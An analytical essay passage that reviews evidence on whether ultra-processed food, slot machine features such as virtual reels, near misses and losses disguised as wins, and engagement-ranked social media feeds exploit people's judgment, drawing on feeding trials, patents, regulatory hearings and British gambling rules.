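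*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) lists the average composition of two sets of snacks offered in a feeding trial, which can be compared with the thresholds. The set that came mostly from ultra-processed foods had 1,454 milligrams of sodium per 1,000 calories and 2.8 calories per gram, or about 4.1 milligrams of sodium per gram, which is 0.41 per cent of the weight. Since fat supplied 44 per cent of the calories, a food with this composition would be hyperpalatable through fat and salt. It would not qualify through fat and sugar, because sugar supplied only about 10 per cent of the calories.

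The other set contained only unprocessed snacks and had hardly any sodium, but 42 per cent of its calories came from fat and about 38 per cent from sugar, counted at 4 calories per gram. The thresholds apply to single foods rather than to averages over a tray, but a homemade mix of nuts and dried fruit with these same figures would count as hyperpalatable.

The thresholds for hyperpalatable food are based on composition, not on measurements of how good the food tastes. According to *Are All Ultra-Processed Foods Created Equal?*, researchers took foods that earlier publications had described as highly palatable, sorted them into three clusters, and used roughly the lowest nutrient values in each cluster as cut-offs. The cut-offs captured 70 of the 75 foods in those publications and mostly excluded fresh ones. The definition excludes drinks, so it does not cover Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper, even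 though Moskowitz carefully adjusted it so that people would like it.

"Ultra-processed" describes how and why a food is made. The term comes from the Nova classification, which runs from unprocessed foods to industrial formulations that combine extracts of foods with additives. Breakfast cereals, sweets and mass-produced bread usually belong to the last group. On 2 December 2026 the US government proposed its first definition. *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that the draft automatically includes anything with certified food colours or non-nutritive sweeteners. It may also include foods with preservatives or with ingredients that modify flavour or texture, so a product can meet the definition without tasting good.

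Hyperpalatable and ultra-processed foods overlap a good deal. *Nutrients or processing?* examined 2,665 foods and drinks from a British dietary survey and classified 1,246 of them as hyperpalatable. Of these, 994 were ultra-processed and 252 were not. *The Italian food environment may confer protection from hyper-palatable foods* found that the most common kind of hyperpalatable food in Italy combined fat and salt. About two thirds of the items of that kind were preserved meats and cheeses, which people were making long before tasting panels existed. The same study compared biscuits on sale in Italy and the United States and found that 196 of 205 American products were hyperpalatable, but only 14 of 27 Italian ones. The Italian sample is small, but it suggests that a biscuit can sell well enough to stay on the shelf without meeting the thresholds for hyperpalatability.

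### Do people eat more of it?

Hall and colleagues ran the first randomized trial of whether ultra-processed food makes people eat more. They admitted ten men and ten women to a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered about twice as much food as each person needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. They matched the meals served on the two diets for calories, sugar, salt and fibre, and roughly for fat, carbohydrate and protein.

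People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, and they gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on it, while they lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet. That is a large effect for such a short time. Everyone lived on the ward, so the results did not depend on their memory of what they had eaten.

Participants' ratings do not show that the ultra-processed food tasted better. The average pleasantness ratings of the two diets differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The trial had only 20 participants, so the true difference could plausibly be zero or as much as 11 points, and the trial cannot rule out that the ultra-processed food tasted somewhat better. People also reported similar hunger and fullness on the two diets, after adjustment for how much they had eaten. But they ate the ultra-processed meals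 much faster, by 17 calories a minute.

The two diets also differed in energy density, the number of calories per gram of food. The researchers had matched it only by counting drinks, in which they had dissolved fibre supplements to make up for the lack of fibre in the ultra-processed food. Drinks do little to fill people up. Without them, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 calories per gram and the unprocessed ones 1.06. Someone who stops eating after 500 grams of either takes in about 980 calories from the ultra-processed meals and 530 from the unprocessed ones. *Exposure to processing from ultraprocessed diets and in feeding studies* argues that energy density confounds this trial and the other controlled trials it reviews, so none of them can isolate the effect of processing.

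Protein may have contributed too. People ate almost the same amount of protein on both diets, and the ultra-processed food contained slightly less protein per calorie, so they may have eaten more food to reach a fixed protein target. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most about half the difference. A later trial, *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, gave 21 adults two equally palatable ultra-processed diets and let them eat freely for 54 hours on each. They ate 196 fewer calories a day when the food had 30 per cent protein instead of 13 per cent, but still ate more than they burned.

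Hall and colleagues also found that the difference in calorie intake disappeared one day a week, a result that has received less notice. Participants spent that day in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use, and they ate from a fixed menu that wasn't served on other days. They ate 2,651 calories on the ultra-processed diet and 2,627 on the unprocessed one. Perhaps being shut in a small room changed how they ate, or those two menus were more alike. In either case, people didn't overeat these meals just because they were ultra-processed.

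Hall then designed a trial to separate the possible causes. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) presented interim results from 18 people who spent a week on each of four diets. The diets had similar amounts of protein, fat, carbohydrate, sugar and fibre.

| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyperpalatable food | Calories per gram, without drinks |
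|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |
| Ultra-processed, low density | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |
| Ultra-processed, high density | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, high density, more hyperpalatable | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |

Each row changes mainly one thing from the row above. From the first diet to the last, intake rose by about 1,000 calories a day, in steps of roughly 170, 630 and 200. Only the largest step was statistically significant, and it seems to be the one where energy density nearly doubled. If so, processing by itself and the extra hyperpalatable food each account for about 200 calories or less. The diets again did not differ significantly in how pleasant people found them, and this time they did not differ significantly in how fast people ate either.

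The contrast in hyperpalatable food was fairly weak. Even on the minimally processed menu, 56 per cent of calories came from foods that meet the thresholds, so nobody ate a diet low in them. We can infer little about the effect of going from 10 to 74 per cent from a move from 56 to 74. BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* records that the trial finished in August 2025 with 66 people enrolled. The interim estimates may change when more participants are included.

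Texture is another candidate. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that slow eating and one with foods that people eat quickly. Eating speed had a lasting effect on how many calories people consumed. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* reports that, in an 11-day trial where nearly all the meals were ultra-processed, people ate less on the slower diet and did not compensate by eating more later. A company could therefore get people to eat less of an ultra-processed food by making it chewier.

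### Eight weeks at home

Most people choose what to eat at home, around work and with other food available, over periods longer than two weeks. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, report the UPDATE trial, which is closer to those conditions. They recruited 55 overweight or obese adults in England who got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food, and delivered free food to them for eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight weeks on a minimally processed one. Both diets followed official British advice on healthy eating.

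People lost weight on both diets, an average of 2.06 per cent of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.05 per cent on ultra-processed food. The difference was statistically significant but could plausibly be as small as 0.14 percentage points. Nine in ten participants were women, twelve people dropped out, and the calorie counts came from food diaries. Despite these limitations, the trial makes it hard to argue that ultra-processing inevitably leads to weight gain. Participants got more than 90 per cent of their food from the ultra-processed menu, as planned, and still lost weight, presumably because the menu was chosen to meet nutritional guidelines.

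Unlike in Hall and colleagues' trial, participants here preferred the flavours of the ultra-processed diet. They also rated its delivery and preparation more highly, by a somewhat larger margin. Liking the food and not having to cook may therefore both be part of the explanation when people eat at home.

These results bear on two judgments that the food might fool: how pleasant it is, and whether to keep eating. A tasting panel measures the first. The second seems to depend more on the weight of food, the time spent chewing and perhaps the protein than on the calories. On the ward, people ate more calories when given ultra-processed food, with no clear difference in the pleasure they reported. Ross-Smith counted gull chicks' pecks without being able to know what the chicks enjoyed, and by that kind of behavioural measure some ultra-processed food is supernormal. There is less support for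 the popular version of the theory, in which the food simply tastes too good to resist.

### Whether the food is addictive

On 2 December 2025 the city attorney of San Francisco sued several large food companies for knowingly marketing addictive products. The complaint, which follows the model of earlier cases against tobacco companies, accuses them of acting "with the intent of hacking human biological instincts and processes". David Ludwig, a specialist in childhood obesity, responds to it in Ludwig (2026), *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*

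Ludwig thinks the concept of "hyper-palatability" is circular. Researchers define hyperpalatable foods by nutrient combinations they associate with overeating, then explain the overeating by calling the foods hyperpalatable. He cites a review which concluded that palatability affects what people eat but not how much. If the nutrients are responsible, he asks, why don't home-cooked dishes with the same nutrients cause addiction? And if an additive is responsible, what could so many chemically different additives have in common?

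The charge of circularity is fair when applied to the definition, because a list of foods cannot explain why people overeat them. But the thresholds can still support a prediction, which researchers can test by putting more of these foods on a menu and seeing whether people eat more, as Hall's four-diet trial did. The claim that palatability does not affect how much people eat is also disputed. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* cites research in which people ate more as palatability rose.

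Ludwig's own explanation is metabolic. Milling and refining break down the structure of grains and fruit, so the body digests the starch and sugar quickly. He describes an experiment he contributed to, which compared two meals with the same calories, nutrients and sweetness, one of which digested faster. Four hours after the faster-digesting meal, people had lower blood sugar, felt hungrier and showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region linked to craving and addiction. If he is right, food can increase the desire to eat again without being delicious. He notes that many foods people binge on, such as bread and popcorn, are rather bland.

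Some newer evidence supports Ludwig. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin substantially more than an unprocessed meal with nearly identical nutrients. But the metabolic theory doesn't easily explain the results of the feeding trials. Hall's slides list glycaemic load, a measure of how much a meal should raise blood sugar, among the factors he matched in the 2019 trial, and people still ate 508 calories more. Ludwig also argues that the low-fat products of the 1980s and 1990s had lower energy density but didn't make people thinner, whereas energy density seems to have mattered most in Hall's later trial. Both theories could be partly right, since the metabolic theory concerns hunger hours after a meal and the energy-density theory concerns how much a person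 eats before feeling full.

Activity in a reward region is also weak evidence of addiction. Ordinary hunger depends on some brain process that makes people want food, and a healthy appetite would increase that desire after a dip in blood sugar.

Much of the supernormal account does not depend on addiction. A gull chick that has never seen a parent pecks harder at the red rod the first time it sees it, so its response cannot come from tolerance, withdrawal or habit. People may likewise prefer a biscuit to an apple, eat soft food too quickly or misjudge a calorie-dense meal by its weight, even when the food is new to them. These mechanisms could add several hundred calories a day without any craving between meals.

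Stronger claims can't be explained without an addiction-like mechanism. Some people say that they cannot stop eating a food, that they want it more the more they eat, or that they keep eating it long after they have decided not to and no longer enjoy it. Liking the food too much doesn't alone explain this. Such eating is also a mistake by the person's own considered judgment, whatever it does to their health.

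The feeding trials provide some evidence about addiction, though they were not designed to test for it. If ultra-processed food made people need more and more of it, their intake should rise over time. In Hall and colleagues' trial, daily intake fell by about 25 calories with each day on the ultra-processed diet, though in the second week people still ate 459 calories a day more than on the unprocessed diet. Two weeks may be too short for a rise to appear, particularly in adults who already ate such food.

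UPDATE provides modest evidence the other way. Participants' control over their cravings improved more on the minimally processed diet, as did their ability to resist a food they had named as one they craved. Cravings for savoury food also fell further on that diet, while the difference for sweet food was not quite significant. These results would be expected if eating ultra-processed foods sustains the desire for them. But control over cravings also improved on the ultra-processed diet, and participants could see which diet they were on, so they may have expected the minimally processed one to help. These averages don't rule out that a minority of people have a compulsive relationship with certain foods, but an improvement of some points in a craving score over eight weeks falls far short of showing that a food is addictive in the way that cigarettes are.

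### What the companies were selecting for

Moss has no doubt that companies tried to get people "hooked". He interviewed more than 300 people who worked or had worked in the industry and obtained thousands of pages of internal memos. Executives spoke of competing for "stomach share", the portion of a customer's digestive space one company's brand could win from another's. They also knew about the consequences. In April 1999 the heads of the largest American food companies met in Minneapolis, where Michael Mudd, a vice president of Kraft, showed them 114 slides about obesity and drew a comparison with cigarettes. He proposed that they cut back on salt, sugar and fat and study what was driving people to overeat.

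According to people who were there, Stephen Sanger, the head of General Mills, replied that shoppers bought what they liked and liked what tasted good, and that he would not jeopardize successful recipes. The meeting ended without agreement.

Sanger's reply shows that he was indifferent to the harm, or at least unwilling to pay to prevent it, but he describes trying to make food that tastes good and sells. The Dr Pepper data and the failure of Red Fusion both fit that description. A company that knew how to bypass its customers' judgment would hardly have launched a drink they found disgusting.

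Price and convenience also explain much of why people eat ultra-processed food. Hall and colleagues estimated that the ingredients for 2,000 calories a day of ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week, compared with $151 for unprocessed meals. They also note that ultra-processed food keeps well, carries little risk from microbes and needs little or no preparation. For a parent with an hour between work and bedtime, it may be the better choice by any standard they would endorse.

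Some properties that seem to cause overeating could come from these ordinary goals. Removing water makes food last longer and cost less to ship, and it also packs more calories into each gram. Refined flour is cheap and versatile, and also soft and quick to eat. Government advice played a part too. Ludwig recalls that in 1990 US health officials called on the industry to offer at least 5,000 reduced-fat products, and that manufacturers complied by replacing fat with starch and sugar and adding ingredients to imitate what they had taken out.

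The plainer account therefore explains most of the products' features. It does not entirely clear the companies, because selecting for sales partly selects for how much people eat. If two crackers taste equally good but people finish a packet of one in half the time, that cracker will tend to sell more, and a company that keeps its bestsellers will keep it. This process would leave no memo about overeating, so the two accounts are difficult to tell apart from documents alone.

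Tobacco companies have owned food brands, but ownership alone doesn't show that they developed food differently or more deliberately than their rivals. Philip Morris owned the meat company Oscar Mayer in the 1980s, when Americans were cutting back on red meat and bologna sales were suffering. Moss describes Oscar Mayer executives who worried about pressure from their new bosses. Philip Morris knew how to sell a product that harmed its customers, but the innovation Moss describes at Oscar Mayer was putting old products in new packages. Stronger evidence would show that tobacco-owned brands changed their recipes after the purchase in ways that rivals did not, and that people ate more as a result.

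## Slot machines

Slot machine makers left a clearer record than food companies, whose memos leave doubt about whether anyone wanted customers to overeat. The slot machine makers had to describe their designs to patent examiners and defend them to gambling regulators. They also had a lot of money at stake. Slot machines supplied about 71 per cent of casino revenue in Atlantic City in 2015, according to *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (2017), a review of 51 studies by Barton, Yazdani and colleagues.

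### How the machine picks an outcome

On an old mechanical slot machine, the reels determined the outcome. The player pulled a lever, the reels spun, and a pin dropped into a groove in each reel to stop it. If each of three reels had 22 stops and one jackpot symbol, all three jackpot symbols landed on the payline, the line across the window that counts, on average once in 22 × 22 × 22 spins, or 10,648. To offer a bigger prize, a casino had to make it rarer by adding reels or stops. But players could see those, and they thought bigger machines gave them a worse chance.

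Telnaes (1984), in *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*, patented a way round this. A computer picks a random number from a list, known as a virtual reel, that has more entries than the physical reel has stops. Each number stands for a stop, and several numbers can stand for the same one. The machine then halts the reel at the chosen stop. In one of the patent's examples, a reel has 22 stops and two cherries, while its virtual reel has 44 stops and three cherries. The chance of a cherry falls from 9.1 to 6.8 per cent, but the reel looks the same.

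The random number generator in a modern slot machine runs continuously. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, describe it as cycling through about 4.3 billion values at roughly a thousand a second. When the player bets, the machine uses the current value to determine where the reels will stop. The reels start to spin only after that, so nothing the player does while they spin affects the result.

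Telnaes gives some ordinary reasons for the invention, such as making machines harder to tamper with and letting a factory fit the same reels to all of them. But he also writes that players should perceive a machine "to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

Suppose a visible reel has 22 stops, with 11 blanks between 11 symbols, and one of the symbols is the jackpot. The virtual reel has 64 stops. The designer assigns one to the jackpot, five to the blank just above it and five to the blank just below, and spreads the other 53 over the rest of the visible reel. Whenever one of those two blanks lands on the payline, the player sees the jackpot symbol right next to the line.

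| | Even reel with 22 stops | Weighted reel with 64 virtual stops |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot on the line (one reel) | 1 in 22 | 1 in 64 |
| Jackpot just off the line (one reel) | 2 in 22 | 10 in 64 |
| Jackpot on or next to the line on all three reels | 1 in 394 | 1 in 197 |
| Three jackpots on the line | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 262,144 |

On the weighted reel, the jackpot symbol stops just off the payline ten times as often as on it, compared with twice as often on the even reel. The jackpot is about 25 times rarer than the visible reels suggest, yet the player sees a jackpot symbol on every reel at once twice as often as with even reels. At ten spins a minute, a player who trusted the visible reels would expect to wait about 18 hours for the jackpot, but the average wait is 437 hours.

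Real machines use this arrangement. *Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) describes a 72-stop virtual reel with five blanks on either side of its most valuable symbol, a technique known as clustering. Virtual reels don't require clustering, since a designer could put a single blank on each side of every symbol. Some games don't need virtual reels to afford their jackpots either, although that is the usual justification for them. One game Harrigan lists has the same odds as the example, 1 in 262,144, but pays only 1,000 credits for a one-credit bet. The casino could easily afford that prize with even reels, which would return about 9 per cent of the money players bet through the jackpot, compared with 0.4 per cent for the weighted reels. The casino may return some of the difference as smaller wins, so the player doesn't necessarily lose more overall.

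### What the makers told the regulator

In 1983 the company Elsinore asked Nevada's Gaming Control Board to approve virtual reels. According to the hearing transcripts, which Harrigan reviewed, Elsinore had been testing 44 machines in a Las Vegas casino for about three months, offering $2,500 jackpots to players betting nickels. Colin Foster, who worked for another slot machine company, had seen them there while showing his mother-in-law around. He told her to play one because he thought the casino had made a mistake and could not afford such a prize, and he told the Board that it owed him his money back.

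Two larger manufacturers also objected. The president of Bally's Nevada distributor wrote that if a reel shows four sevens but plays as if it had one, the machine misleads the player visually. He added, through a Board member, that Bally would design such machines too if the Board approved them. Ray Pike, a lawyer for IGT, worried that jackpot symbols appeared near the payline much more often than on it, and called this "false advertising". Asked whether IGT would make such machines if they were legal, he said it would "certainly want to offer that", because they would give it a competitive advantage. The Board approved virtual reels unanimously.

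Bally and IGT both considered a feature misleading but expected to adopt it if their competitors could, as Yudkowsky's argument about sellers predicts. By 1989, according to a Nevada commissioner, nearly every machine in the state had some form of near miss.

Nevada did ban one way of producing near misses. Machines made by the company Universal first determined that the player had lost, then chose which losing combination to display, often one with jackpot symbols on the payline. Nevada still allowed clustering. When Harrigan was writing, Ontario's draft standards let a jackpot symbol appear next to the payline up to 12 times as often as on it, so the weighted reel in the example would have passed. Australia and New Zealand prohibited displays that improperly indicated a near miss.

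A player who works out the odds from the visible reels ends up with a false belief about them. Calling this an error doesn't require a theory of welfare, so the case is simpler than that of a biscuit. It is less clear how many players reason this way. Foster did, although he knew the business, and Telnaes thought a machine's appearance might influence players more than published odds. But Foster's experience is an anecdote and Telnaes's view is a commercial judgment, and some players probably never think about the odds at all.

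### Losses that sound like wins

Older machines had one payline. A modern video slot machine may have 15 or more, some zigzagging across the screen, and the player can bet on all of them at once. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010), in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, give an example from the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania. A player bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, at 5 cents a credit. Three clams line up on one of the lines, which pays 25 credits. The player has bet $3.75 and got back $1.25, a loss of $2.50. But the machine draws a line through the clams, counts up the 25 credits and plays the chimes that accompany a win, whereas it goes quiet when no line pays.

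Dixon and colleagues call this a loss disguised as a win. They obtained the game's design documents through a freedom of information request and analysed all 259,440,000 possible outcomes.

| Lines bet on | Wins | Losses disguised as wins | Ordinary losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

Someone who bets on all 15 lines hears a celebration on about one spin in three, instead of one in twenty. More than half of these celebrations follow a loss. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* notes that players tend to bet on the maximum number of lines.

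The celebration is misleading, but spreading a bet is not a bad idea in itself. If every line pays at the same rate, betting 15 credits across 15 lines loses as much on average as betting them all on one line, and the player's balance fluctuates less. A cautious person who has decided to gamble might well prefer that.

Dixon and colleagues tested how people respond to losses disguised as wins by recruiting 46 students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year. The students played Lobstermania on a real machine for half an hour, betting on all 15 lines, while the researchers measured their skin conductance, which increases when people sweat with excitement. In the 40 students with usable recordings, disguised losses and real wins produced similar responses, and both were stronger than the response to ordinary losses.

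The students' heart rates, however, slowed more after real wins than after either kind of loss, which Dixon and colleagues attribute to the larger number of sights and sounds that accompany a real win. The students were also gambling with the researchers' money, and at least one later study, included in Barton and colleagues' review, found no effect of disguised losses on skin conductance. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that the body responds to disguised losses and wins in the same way.

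The evidence on players' memory of wins is more consistent. Stop Predatory Gambling's *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* (2013) describes another of Dixon's experiments, in which players won 28 times on average. They estimated 33 wins with the sound off and 36 with it on, so most of the overestimate was present even without the sound.

In *"Losses disguised as wins" in electronic gambling machines contribute to win overestimation*, Myles, Bennett and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on 940 people, many of whom gambled often. Each person watched a short video of slot machine play with two real wins and either three disguised losses or none. The researchers then asked how many times the player had won more than the amount bet. The average answer was 3.02 with the disguised losses and 2.14 without them. High-risk gamblers made the same mistake, so experience doesn't seem to prevent it.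 Because the question defined a win, it's unlikely that people were just using the word more loosely than the researchers.

### Near misses

Harrigan quotes the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to play again, and pointed out that near misses cost the machine's owner nothing. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known test of how near misses feel. Participants played a game with two reels of six pictures each. Either the participant or the computer chose a picture on the left reel, and then the right reel spun. If it stopped on the same picture, which happened on a sixth of the spins, the participant won 50 pence. On a third of the spins, it stopped one place away from a match.

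Forty volunteers rated each result. When they had chosen the picture themselves, they found a near miss less pleasant than a complete miss, but it made them more eager to keep playing. Near misses did not increase their desire to play when the computer had chosen. Brain scans of 15 other volunteers showed more activity after near misses in two regions that also responded to wins, the ventral striatum and the anterior insula.

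A beginner at darts who lands just beside the bullseye has reason to feel encouraged, because near misses are a sign of improving skill. On a slot machine, near misses don't help predict the next spin. Clark and colleagues suggest that gambling games may exploit a learning system that evolved for activities like darts, where skill matters. This fits the finding that near misses encouraged people to keep playing only when they chose the picture themselves, and so could imagine they were getting better at it.

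However, the ratings in this experiment do not measure whether near misses make people play for longer. Pisklak and colleagues reviewed studies of this question and found serious problems with some of the most cited ones. In one, people who had seen near misses on 30 per cent of spins played an average of about 10 more spins after the wins stopped, compared with 6 for the 15 per cent group and 7 for the 45 per cent group. But individuals varied so much that a few persistent players could have produced the difference. In another study, people who kept getting near misses played longer than those who did not. But in the first part of that experiment, a near miss had come before every win and three quarters of near misses had been followed by a win on the next spin, so the players had good reason to be encouraged by them.

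In their own experiments, Pisklak and colleagues had eight pigeons peck at a disc for food, with three coloured lights as the reels. They then stopped the wins and replaced them with either near misses or a less win-like pattern. The birds pecked less with near misses in one version and more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. The same method also produced no significant difference in 178 students who played for small amounts of money.

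These results provide only weak evidence that near misses have no effect. The students' game cost 5 cents a play and paid 40 cents on one play in five, so they gained an average of 3 cents a play until the wins stopped, which is very unlike a casino. In a third experiment, pigeons learned that one stimulus predicted food, but even that stimulus did not make them respond more once the food had stopped. The test may therefore be too insensitive to detect a real effect.

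Newer studies have found that near misses can affect what people do next. In *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024) report preregistered experiments on a simulated online machine, each with about 150 to 170 people. After near misses, people were keener to continue, started the next spin sooner and bet more on it than after complete misses. They also rated near misses as more pleasant, the opposite of the 2009 result, and a second experiment confirmed this. For scratch cards, however, FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* records a preregistered replication in which near misses increased the urge to gamble but did not affect how many people bought more cards.

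Near misses probably affect the next bet, but the evidence that they prolong a session is poor. Some researchers still repeat the older claim that they do. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (2026), for example, states that near misses on 30 per cent of spins increase persistence. Even if near misses do not prolong a session, faster and larger bets could cost a player a good deal of money.

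### Playing to stay absorbed

The anthropologist Natasha Schüll interviewed slot machine designers and regular players in Las Vegas, and Dixon and colleagues quote some of the designers. Randy Adams of Anchor Gaming told Schüll that the perception is "that you're winning all the time, when you're really not", and Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming said, "Positive reinforcement hides loss." The designers evidently understood disguised losses well before psychologists measured players' skin conductance.

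Schüll also found that the industry pays close attention to "time on device", which is how long a player stays at a machine. A simple formula explains its commercial value:

expected loss = bet per spin × spins per hour × hours × share the machine keeps

Someone who bets $1 a spin, 600 times an hour, on a machine that keeps 10 per cent loses an average of $60 an hour. A designer who keeps that player there for another hour earns the casino another $60. These earnings give designers much better feedback than Moskowitz had from his tasters, because they reflect what people do with their own money over a whole session.

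Many of Schüll's regular players said they were not playing to win. They wanted to stay in an absorbed state, which some called "the zone", where they thought about nothing else. If they are right about themselves, much of the error described above matters less. They do not expect to come out ahead, so a false belief about the jackpot may have little influence on their decision to play. Some players may want disguised losses. Barton and colleagues cite a study in which players deliberately bet on more lines to get more disguised losses and fewer plain ones, which would make sense for someone who dislikes the silence after an ordinary loss.

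These players are also right that the machine absorbs them, and being absorbed is no more a mistake in itself than a child's love of a teddy bear. A woman who sets aside $60 for an evening, enjoys the hour and doesn't regret it the next morning has paid about as much as she might for a concert. It would be presumptuous to tell her she chose wrongly.

She could still be wrong about the price. If she remembers more wins than she had, she may think her hour cost $30 when it cost $60. *Electronic Gaming Machine Consumers' Understanding of Past & Future Spending* linked a survey of customers at a Sydney club to the club's records. Its researchers predicted, from earlier work, that most people would remember losing less than they had. A player who does this is mistaken by her own considered judgment, even if she never cared about winning, because she is weighing the hour's absorption against the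 wrong cost.

Other players know what they lose and have not been misled about the odds, yet they regret playing and come back the next day. Some ask casinos to ban them through self-exclusion schemes. On reflection they think they should stop, so playing is a mistake by their own standard, but a more accurate estimate of wins and losses would not help them much. The machine seems to affect their motivation more directly than their beliefs. Their welfare is also hard to assess. Barton and colleagues report that slot machines appear to attract more people with depression than other forms of gambling do. An hour without painful thoughts may be worth a lot to someone with depression, though losing the rent money will probably add to their distress.

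### The British rules

In October 2021 Britain's Gambling Commission introduced rules for online slots, which had the highest average losses of any online gambling product. The Racing Post's *Government welcomes new measures to make online slot games safer* gives the average spend as £67 a month per slots player, compared with £45 for betting on real events. The Commission banned spins faster than 2.5 seconds, automatic play, and features that sped up play or gave an illusion of control. It also banned sounds and images that celebrated a return no bigger than the stake. Britain has lowered the maximum bet as well.

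A limit on speed or stakes reduces expected loss directly, so it can protect even a player who understands the game. A ban on celebrating losses helps mainly people who would otherwise mistake a loss for a win. But the speed limit still allows 1,440 spins an hour, more than twice the rate in the $60 example.

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of Online Games Design changes* (2023) found that play had become less intense, with no harmful side effects. Lewis Silkin's *A prime slot* (2023), a law firm's summary, adds that players had not raised their bets to make up for slower spins, and that some other measures had not changed. The Commission acknowledged that many people had already been playing more slowly than the new limit. According to Focus Gaming News' *UK Gambling Commission says slot reforms helped reduce play intensity*, the Commission claimed only "some evidence" of an effect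 and relied on a regular telephone survey. All operators had to adopt the rules by the same date, so there was no comparable group of British players still using the old games.

Myles, Bennett and Newall (2026) tested more directly whether companies stopped celebrating losses. For *Cue the sad trombone*, they placed 1,904 bets with their own money on 26 popular online slots in early 2024. On 197 bets they had a disguised loss, meaning they got some money back, but less than their stake. Seventeen of the games followed disguised losses with sounds they also used for wins. Often, a game played a long sequence of sounds after a win and only the sequence's final chime after a disguised loss. The researchers then played recordings to 400 British gamblers, who on average judged 15 of 19 sounds for disguised losses to be positive.

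Most of the games still signalled success when players had lost money, partly because the Commission's guidance defines celebration as using effects "associated with a win". A company can comply by composing a different cheerful sound and using it only for losses. Three games played no sound at all after a disguised loss, which the researchers consider closest to the purpose of the rule. But under the guidance, games should play a brief sound after every return, so these three may have broken it. The recordings don't show whether companies deliberately evaded the rule or made the smallest change they thought would satisfy it.

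Removing the sound after disguised losses might not solve the problem either. Myles and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this reduced people's errors only slightly, by an amount that was not statistically significant. Playing the same negative sound after both disguised and ordinary losses worked much better. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, found that such sounds also made players respond to disguised losses more as they respond to ordinary ones. In another experiment that Myles and colleagues describe, a short video explaining disguised losses also reduced people's errors, so many players can correct at least this mistake once someone points it out.

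## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media company can show each user a different sequence of posts. It records what that person has watched, liked and skipped, and can change the sequence the next time they open the app. A slot machine offers every player the same game, so its designers have to settle for whatever works on most of them.

### How the ranking works

When someone opens a social media app, the company's software first collects perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand candidate posts from the many millions available. Some come from accounts the person follows, and others come from strangers whose posts held the attention of similar users. A statistical model then predicts how the person would respond to each candidate. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in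 April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten types of engagement, such as whether the user would retweet the post, reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

The software then combines the predictions into a single score, typically by giving each one a weight and adding them up. Here is a small example with invented weights:

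score = chance of a like + 10 × chance of a reply + 0.02 × expected seconds of viewing

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Expected seconds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.60 |
| A stranger's insult to the user's political party | 0.05 | 0.08 | 10 | 1.05 |

The insult ranks first, mostly because the user is more likely to reply to it, even if the reply would be hostile. If the company reduced the weight on replies from 10 to 1, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.42 to the insult's 0.33.

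Companies choose the weights partly through live experiments. In an A/B test, they randomly give some users a new version of the ranking, leave the rest with the old one, and compare how long people stay or how many come back. They keep the version that does better and test another. The prediction model also keeps learning from users' latest responses. If the user replies to the insult, the model will probably predict a slightly higher chance of a reply to the next one.

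The software searches for posts that will engage a particular user, while the company searches for a ranking formula that engages users in general. People who write posts also search for what gets engagement. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking system changes what people produce by rewarding some kinds of content over others. For example, someone who notices that insults reach more readers than holiday photos may start writing insults.

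This is far more optimization pressure than Moskowitz could apply to Dr Pepper with 61 formulas. But Moskowitz asked his tasters whether they liked the drink, whereas a ranking system mostly uses data on what people do. According to Milli and colleagues, companies rarely get explicit feedback from users, such as survey answers or clicks on a "Do not recommend" button, so engagement remains the main target. This relies on the assumption that people want what they choose, which economists call revealed preference.

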